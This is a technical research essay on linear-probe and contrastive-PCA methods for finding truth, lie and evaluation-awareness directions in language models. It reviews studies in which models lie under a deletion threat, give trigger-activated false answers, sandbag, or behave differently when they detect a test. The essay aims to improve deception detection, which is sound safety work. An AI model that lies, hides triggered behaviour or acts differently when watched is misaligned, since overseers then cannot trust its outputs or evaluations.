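Contrast-Consistent Search (Burns et al.) uses pairs of statements such as "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" to look for a truth direction. One statement in each pair must be true and the other false, but the method does not need labels showing which is which.

The first step is to centre the affirmations and the negations separately, which removes the average effect of the word "not". A linear probe with weights θ then turns each activation x into a probability, p(x) = σ(θᵀx), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the version that Schouten and Bloem use, training minimizes the average of

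[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one probability is close to 0 or 1, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 cannot make both terms small.

A probe's training starts from random weights, which can affect its accuracy. Schouten and Bloem trained 30 probes on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. At the token containing the answer, accuracy was 99% in every run for statements about cities. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

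### The search as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem had concluded that the two projections should cancel relative to their own size. They turned this into an eigenvalue problem, which has no random starting point. Let C₊ and C₋ be the covariances of the affirmations and negations, and let K be the cross-covariance, which measures how the two members of a pair vary together. Along a direction v, the paired sums have variance

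vᵀ(C₊ + C₋ + K + Kᵀ)v

Subtracting the statements' own variance, vᵀ(C₊ + C₋)v, from the variance of the paired sums leaves vᵀ(K + Kᵀ)v, where K is the cross-covariance between the paired statements. A feature that flips between the two statements has a negative cross-covariance, so the best direction minimizes this quantity. Applying the same subtraction to the variance of the paired differences reverses the sign, so maximizing the result gives the same direction.

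The version with differences is equivalent to contrastive PCA with the paired differences as the target and all the statements pooled together as the background. Here α is 2 because the pooled covariance is half of C₊ + C₋. Schouten and Bloem also tried using the ratio of the two variances instead of their difference.

To see what the background adds, suppose the two statements in each pair share a topic, their wording varies independently, and the truth coordinate is 1 for one statement and −1 for the other.

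| Axis | Variance of statements | Variance of paired differences | Contrastive score, α = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 25 | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| Wording | 9 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Truth | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

PCA on the paired differences would return a direction that tracks wording, while both contrastive versions return one that tracks truth. The result was similar in Llama-2-7B with activations read at the full stop after the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

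| Dataset | PCA on paired differences | Subtraction | Ratio | Contrast-Consistent Search (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 51 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| Number comparisons | 56 | 93 | 94 | 92 |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 89 | 88 | 88 |
| Translations | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 49 | 48 | 47 | 47 |

On the first three datasets, PCA found the right direction but ranked it too low. Its second component was 97% accurate on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and its fourth was 94% accurate on comparisons. Subtracting the statements' variance moved these directions to the top without using any truth labels. This is the best evidence so far that background variance can hide a truth-related direction in a language model and that removing it helps. But the gain depended on the token, and at the answer token, PCA on paired differences matched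 the contrastive versions on these three datasets.

COPA shows what can go wrong without labels. Each question offers two possible causes or effects of an event, such as guests being gracious or going hungry after their host served dinner. The leading direction tracked whether the chosen outcome was pleasant. The second direction predicted the correct choice with 70% accuracy, but a researcher would need labels to know to use it. Two eigenvalues stood out instead of one, which hinted at the problem.

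Contrast-Consistent Search builds its background from the same statements as its target, so the researcher does not need a second dataset with matching nuisance variation. But it does need pairs in which the feature is certain to flip. Negating a sentence flips its truth, but no such edit is certain to make an honest model lie. A truth direction could still expose a lie if the model asserted something it represented as false, although experiments by Ying and colleagues with sycophantic lies show that truth probes can miss such lies.

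*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) applies PCA to paired differences and reports 89% accuracy in detecting a reasoning model's lies. The prompt that induced the lies threatened the model with deletion if it told the truth, and the neutral prompt contained no threat, so the resulting direction may encode the threat as well as the lie. A contrastive version could use a background of differences between prompts with no threat and prompts with a threat that gives the model no reason to lie.

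### A control that is wrong without lying

Lies differ from honest answers, the natural choice of background data, in content as well as in honesty. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) controlled for this using two copies of GPT-2. One learned to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, in which case it gave a wrong answer. The other, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. Both copies gave the same false answers, but only the first had also learned the true ones.

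Nyoma measured residual rank, which shows how poorly a few directions summarise the activations of one prompt. It is the share of the sum of the singular values that comes from outside the eight largest. In GPT-2 small, the average was 0.165 for triggered lies, 0.077 for the naive liar and 0.076 for honest answers. This suggests that being wrong did not cause the high score for triggered lies, since the naive liar was also wrong but scored about the same as honest answers.

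The experiment does not isolate lying, because only the lies came with a trigger word. Extra tokens can raise the score, and a prompt with eight tokens or fewer always scores zero. In a separate role-play test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, padding the honest prompts to the length of the deceptive ones raised their score from 0.160 to 0.179, about a quarter of the way to the lies' 0.238. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on wrong answers also may not erase what it had learned earlier. A repeat of the experiment should include the trigger in the naive liar's prompts and test how much of that earlier learning remains.

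Al Zami and colleagues built a similar control without fine-tuning. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 about unrecorded details that nobody could know, and followed each with the same denial of knowledge. The denial was false only for the first group. The difference between the two groups' means gave a "knowledge direction", which they tested on lies and honest denials that all read "I do not know the answer."

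| Model | AUROC | Upper limit for 95% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

For Qwen and Gemma, the team reconstructed comparable test sets, though Gemma's contained only 34 lies. The main character-based directions stayed within the random range on Llama, so controlling the wording revealed a signal that those directions did not detect. But the questions still differed in topic, and a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. The direction is also far from usable as a practical lie detector. On Llama, at a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, it caught an average of 21% of lies across five datasets.

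### The missing experiment

The same kind of control could supply a background for contrastive PCA. Suppose a model acts as a drug company's spokesman after reading a briefing that says a trial failed. Some of its replies admit the failure and others claim success. These would form the target dataset. The background would contain the same replies, but after briefings that replace the trial result with another sentence of equal length. Both datasets would then have the same variation in replies, but only the target would include replies that contradict what the model had read.

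Suppose lies differ from honest replies by 4 units along an axis for claiming success and by 2 units along an axis for contradicting the briefing. In an even mixture, this difference adds [4, 2 / 2, 1] to the target covariance. If the background contains only honest replies, subtracting it doesn't cancel any of this matrix, whose leading direction is (0.89, 0.45), mostly the claim of success. The proposed background has a variance of 4 along the first axis and none from contradiction. Ignoring other variation, subtracting it once leaves [0, 2 / 2, 1], with leading direction (0.62, 0.79). Subtracting it twice (α = 2) gives (0.33, 0.94).

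The background data must come from a model that was not told the trial's result, not one that was told the opposite. If a model were told that the trial succeeded, any answer that the trial failed would contradict its briefing. Whether answers contradict the briefing would then vary as much in the background data as in the target data, so subtracting the background would remove that variation.

A fair test would fit the direction on such briefings, choose α without using the new datasets, and measure AUROC on Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging. In Llama-3.1-8B, the components chosen by description scored 0.881 and 0.662 respectively, which are the scores to beat. The test should also include honest and deceptive replies with identical wording, and fiction in which a character lies but the model deceives nobody.

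Another baseline is to ask the model to rate how likely its own answer is to be correct. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested this and found that low ratings detected deception with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt requested false answers and up to 0.89 when it did not. Some models trained to give false answers after a trigger rated those answers as likely to be true, so an activation-based detector would be most useful for such models.

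The most important test is to compare contrastive PCA with a difference of means that uses the same control. The difference of means subtracts the average activation for claims of success made without a known result from the average for lies. This would cancel the claim and leave the contradiction, without a covariance matrix or α. If contrastive PCA did no better, the improvement would come from the control data. Contrastive PCA could still be useful when a researcher knows which briefings stated the result but not which replies were lies.

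## Can it separate evaluation awareness from changes in prompt wording?

To study deception, a researcher can keep a reply fixed and change only the text before it. Evaluation awareness is harder to isolate because researchers usually change the prompt's wording to indicate that the model is being tested. A direction found this way may encode the wording instead of evaluation awareness.

### Pairs of test and use prompts

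The usual method is to write each task twice, once as a test and once as ordinary use, and average the differences between the paired activations. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a vector that made a model behave during evaluations as if it were in ordinary use. The researchers had trained the model to write Python type hints only during evaluations, so they could check whether steering worked by looking for the hints. Heidari and colleagues later reused the paper's 16 prompt pairs.

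A test framing can shift the activations both because the model recognises a test and because the words differ, and the average difference includes both effects. Using more prompt pairs reduces the random error, but it doesn't remove the wording effect if the same kind of wording recurs in every pair. The effect of formality would cancel if half of the test prompts were casual. Words such as "score" and "correct" are harder to balance because they occur in almost any description of a test. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the differences that can end up in a steering vector.

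Some pairs don't mention tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used pairs that introduced a text as either a fictional or a real scenario. Steering with vectors from these pairs, and with related sparse autoencoder features, made the model voice evaluation awareness less often. But people also ask for fiction outside tests, so the vectors may change whether the model treats the content as invented.

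Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters whether prompts came from tests or real use. Another model sorted their explanations. Layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters and about 60% of those given by the largest models. Most of the largest models' other reasons involved recalling a benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt. A model's explanation may not match its computation, but an intervention was consistent with these explanations. Rewording the prompts changed the models' answer from "test" to "real use" in 48% of cases, compared with 27% for steering. Steering worked best in the two largest models, at 39% and 41%.

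The steering vector came from 204 prompts published with *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Steering and rewording together raised the average to about 71%, so neither alone removed everything the models used.

### Six framings in five models

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, compared test framings with five other kinds. They wrote 200 prompt pairs for each kind, and the two prompts in a pair asked the same mathematics or knowledge question after different opening instructions:

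- **Evaluation:** the answer will be scored, or a friend is asking casually.
- **Ability:** the model is an expert, or a small model that often makes mistakes.
- **Risk:** errors have consequences, or the question is only practice.
- **Effort:** answer at once, or show all the reasoning.
- **Audience:** explain to a researcher, or to a five-year-old.
- **Intention:** give only a precise answer, or explore the topic freely.

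For each kind, they trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer on activations from the prompt's last token. They also ran PCA on the six differences of means. The table gives the share of variance explained by the first component, the best-layer probe accuracy averaged over the six framings, and two results for evaluation alone.

| Model | First component | Probe accuracy | Evaluation probe on new questions | Effect of evaluation steering |
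|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 91.6% | 0.63 | 0.56 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.9% | 0.85 | 0.97 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.0% | 1.00 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 68.0% | 0.74 | 0.50 | +0.33 |

The probe directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, and the largest cosine between any two was 0.25. Li and colleagues conclude that the raw differences share a large signal that the prompt has been modified, while the probes detect six separate internal states.

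If that is right, the shared signal is what a background dataset should remove. But the PCA result has other possible explanations. Both prompts in a pair begin with an added instruction, so a signal that only marked an added instruction would cancel in the difference. The PCA software may also have subtracted the average of the six differences first, which would have removed anything they shared equally. That would explain why the sixth component's share of the variance rounds to zero in all four models with a full breakdown, because six centred points span at most five dimensions.

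A large first component can also arise without any shared signal. If the six differences were perpendicular to each other but one was six times as long as the rest, the first component would account for 88% of the variance. Lengths could differ this much if one instruction had a much stronger effect, or if the differences came from different layers, since activations tend to grow as layers add to the residual stream. Reporting the lengths and cosines of the six raw differences at a single layer would show whether they share a direction or one is just much longer than the others.

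### What perpendicular probes show

Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n. This is 0.03 for Qwen3-0.6B, whose activations have 1,024 numbers, and the largest of 15 random cosines would be about 0.06. The largest cosine Li and colleagues measured in this model was 0.07, so its probes were about as close to perpendicular as random vectors. The probes were also weak, with an average accuracy of 0.63. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine of 0.25 between the evaluation and intention probes is far too large to be chance, so being scored and being told to give a precise answer evidently have something in common.

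The comparison also takes each probe from its best layer, so the probes can come from different layers. In Qwen3-14B, the evaluation probe came from layer 6 and the audience probe from layer 18. The same concept can have different directions at different layers, so a low cosine similarity between probes from different layers is weak evidence that their concepts differ.

Probes can be perpendicular even when the differences of means are nearly parallel. Suppose two framings have differences of (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and the variances within each class are 1,000, 1 and 1. The differences have a cosine of 0.99. Fisher's discriminant divides each coordinate by its variance and gives (0.01, 1, 0) and (0.01, 0, 1), which are almost perpendicular. The discriminants give the first axis little weight because it varies so much from prompt to prompt. If it had varied little, it would have been the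 easiest way to classify both kinds of pair, and the discriminants would have been nearly parallel. So if there is a large shared signal in the same layer as the probes, it is probably unreliable.

Geometry also can't show that a model uses two directions independently. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating one of two perpendicular directions can change how strongly the other appears in later activations. A better test is to intervene on each direction and measure both behaviours. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) did this in Gemma-2-9B with two refusal directions 75 degrees apart, one for harmful requests and one for self-referential requests. Ablating each direction mainly reduced refusals of the corresponding type of request.

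### Transfer and steering

Li and colleagues tested transfer on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without retraining the probes. They report an average accuracy of 81% across the Qwen models, although their per-model results average 79%. They take the transfer as evidence against shortcuts learned from the training questions. But the new questions came with the same framing sentences, so a probe that had learned to detect the phrase "scored for correctness" would also transfer.

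Some of the samples seem to have been very small. Every probe accuracy for Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Scout is a multiple of one seventh, and every transfer accuracy is a multiple of one quarter, which suggests seven test prompts for the probes and four for transfer.

To steer the models, they added or subtracted each probe direction while the models solved mathematics problems, then scored the style of the responses. The effect in the table is the score with the direction added minus the score with it subtracted. The effort direction worked well in Qwen3-30B, where adding it produced responses 28% shorter than subtracting it did. Accuracy was 88% with the direction added and 81% with it subtracted, a difference of one question out of 16. The ability direction changed accuracy in Qwen3-14B from 25% to 44%, or from four correct answers to seven. The audience direction had almost no effect in the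 three smaller Qwen models, even though its probe was nearly perfect in Qwen3-30B.

Steering Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B by adding the evaluation direction lowered the score, which was expected to rise. The score rises with exam-like features such as formulas and section headings, and falls with contractions such as "we'll". Li and colleagues suggest that the direction and the score have opposite signs.

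Their other measurements suggest a different explanation for each model. In Qwen3-14B, the written test framing made responses slightly less exam-like (by 0.21 points), so steering changed the style in the same direction as the prompt did. In Qwen3-30B, the written framing raised the score by 0.64, but adding the direction lowered it from 5.70 to 5.21, and subtracting the direction also lowered it, to 5.39. That looks more like a general disturbance, or noise from using 16 questions, than a reversed sign.

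Li and colleagues also added all six directions at once. In Qwen3-30B, five of the six scores moved as predicted, which they treat as evidence that the directions are independent. If a coin toss decided whether each score rose or fell, at least five would match the predictions about 11% of the time. Across all five models, 16 of 30 scores moved as predicted, close to the 15 expected by chance.

### A direction from matched pairs

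Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs matched in topic, length and style, which should reduce w. The resulting direction's best-layer AUROCs are all above 0.7, but they come only from comparing MASK prompts with real conversations. The researchers used two other benchmarks, GSM8K mathematics problems and TruthfulQA questions, only to set the threshold for a separate measure of accuracy.

The MASK prompts and real conversations in the test data differ in topic, style and length, a confound that the matched pairs avoid. Random directions scored about 0.5 at every layer, so an arbitrary direction doesn't separate the two sets, but one that encodes the style of a benchmark still could.

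The Nemotron3-49B results give a reason to doubt that the method separates evaluation awareness from prompt wording. A direction that represents being tested should put GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MASK on the same side. In the model's later layers, however, averaging over tokens revealed a signal with the wrong sign. The AUROC there was about 0.3, meaning that the direction usually ranked MASK prompts as more like ordinary use than the real conversations were. The threshold set on GSM8K and TruthfulQA also gave below-chance accuracy on MASK.

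The direction did not track voiced awareness any better when read at the end of the response, which was the text being graded, than at the end of the prompt. Part of the difficulty is that voiced awareness is rare and hard to grade. When Heidari and colleagues regraded the responses with a looser prompt and a 0–100 scale, the share graded positive rose from 3–6% to 57–67% in the post-trained Olmo models. They then read 80 Olmo and Qwen responses that only the looser grader had scored highly, and found an explicit reference to evaluation in four. Most of the others discussed the assigned role or the instructions.

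Whether a model says it is being tested can also depend on instructions unrelated to testing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open-weight models almost never said so, and that removing system-prompt instructions about metacognition eliminated such statements even in capable ones.

Heidari and colleagues describe no comparison of their steering results with those from random vectors of the same length. They also found that the base versions of the Olmo models already separated test prompts from real conversations, so using a base model as the background, as *Skin-Deep* did for refusal, could subtract much of the signal.

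### Crossing test framing with format

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked a range of open models to identify which of Devbunova's prompts were tests. These prompts vary purpose and layout independently. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, because it labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test.

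The models' activations held more information than their answers. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on another set of test and use prompts, then reworded held-out prompts from the same set. Gemma's own accuracy dropped from 57.5% to 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher. The probe therefore didn't depend on exact phrasing, but it may have relied on differences in topic between the test and use prompts, which rewording would preserve.

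They also steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers at once, with matched random vectors as a control. Moving towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points and moving towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount, while the random vectors had no such effect. The direction therefore affects the model's responses, but the effect is the opposite of what one would expect if evaluation awareness made the model behave more safely.

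Training a probe on every combination of two variables does not guarantee that it will detect evaluations in general. Devbunova's second probe, trained on all four combinations, labelled none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. These prompts look like ordinary user requests. According to Devbunova, the probes in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* had consistently flagged safety benchmarks, so the two sets of probes must have learned different things.

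### Unrelated framings as the background

No published study appears to have used framings unrelated to testing as a background for evaluation awareness. The calculation would be simple. Let δ be the difference of means between test and use framings. For each unrelated kind of framing, compute a difference of means b in the same way, and average the matrices bbᵀ to get B. The direction that best separates test from use, relative to the effects of unrelated wording, maximizes

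(vᵀδ)² / vᵀ(B + μI)v

and is proportional to (B + μI)⁻¹δ. This is Fisher's discriminant with the scatter of wording effects in place of the variation within classes.

Suppose test framings shift activations by 6 units along a formality axis and 4 along a testing axis. The difference of means, δ, then points along (0.83, 0.55), which is mostly formality. One background pair compares a formal instruction with a casual one, so b = (6, 0). Another lists the casual version first, so b = (−6, 0). These average to zero, so subtracting their average from δ would change nothing. But B is [36, 0 / 0, 0], because squaring removes the signs. With μ = 1, the filtered direction is (0.04, 1.00), which is almost entirely testing. Unlike subtracting an average background, this method doesn't require the researcher to know which side of an unrelated pair resembles a test.

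In the planted-topic test of Contrastive Covariance Steering, a related filter removed a nuisance that the background contained. The filter can only remove wording effects that are in the background, and a background of five framings penalizes at most five directions. One framing with a very large effect could also dominate B, so it would be sensible to scale the differences to equal length first.

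Li and colleagues' other five framings are an obvious first background, but subtracting them could remove part of the signal, because a demand for a precise answer or a warning that errors matter may itself suggest a test. Better framings would use the vocabulary of tests without implying that the model is being tested. For example, one prompt could say that students answered the question in a scored exam last year, and its partner could say that friends discussed it over dinner. Other pairs could vary formality, length or layout.

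The test framings should also vary. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates a model's remarks that the user is testing its ability from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. Qwen3-32B's compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with remarks about ability. A single direction fitted to a mixture of both kinds could hide this difference.

A convincing result would require new phrasings of the test framings, crossed prompts that pair each purpose with each layout, and unrelated framings left out of B. On the crossed prompts, where layout doesn't predict purpose, the filtered direction should separate test from use with a higher AUROC than the plain difference of means. On the held-out unrelated framings, its AUROC should be close to 0.5. A probe trained with labels on the crossed prompts would show how much information about purpose is available in the activations. If that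 probe succeeded and the filtered direction did not, filtering against B probably removed some of the test signal, or B didn't capture some of the wording changes.

Steering with the filtered direction should then change the model's behavior in tests more than random vectors of the same length do, and the change should go beyond more formal replies. As with deception, the filtered direction should also outperform a difference of means computed from equally varied test wording.
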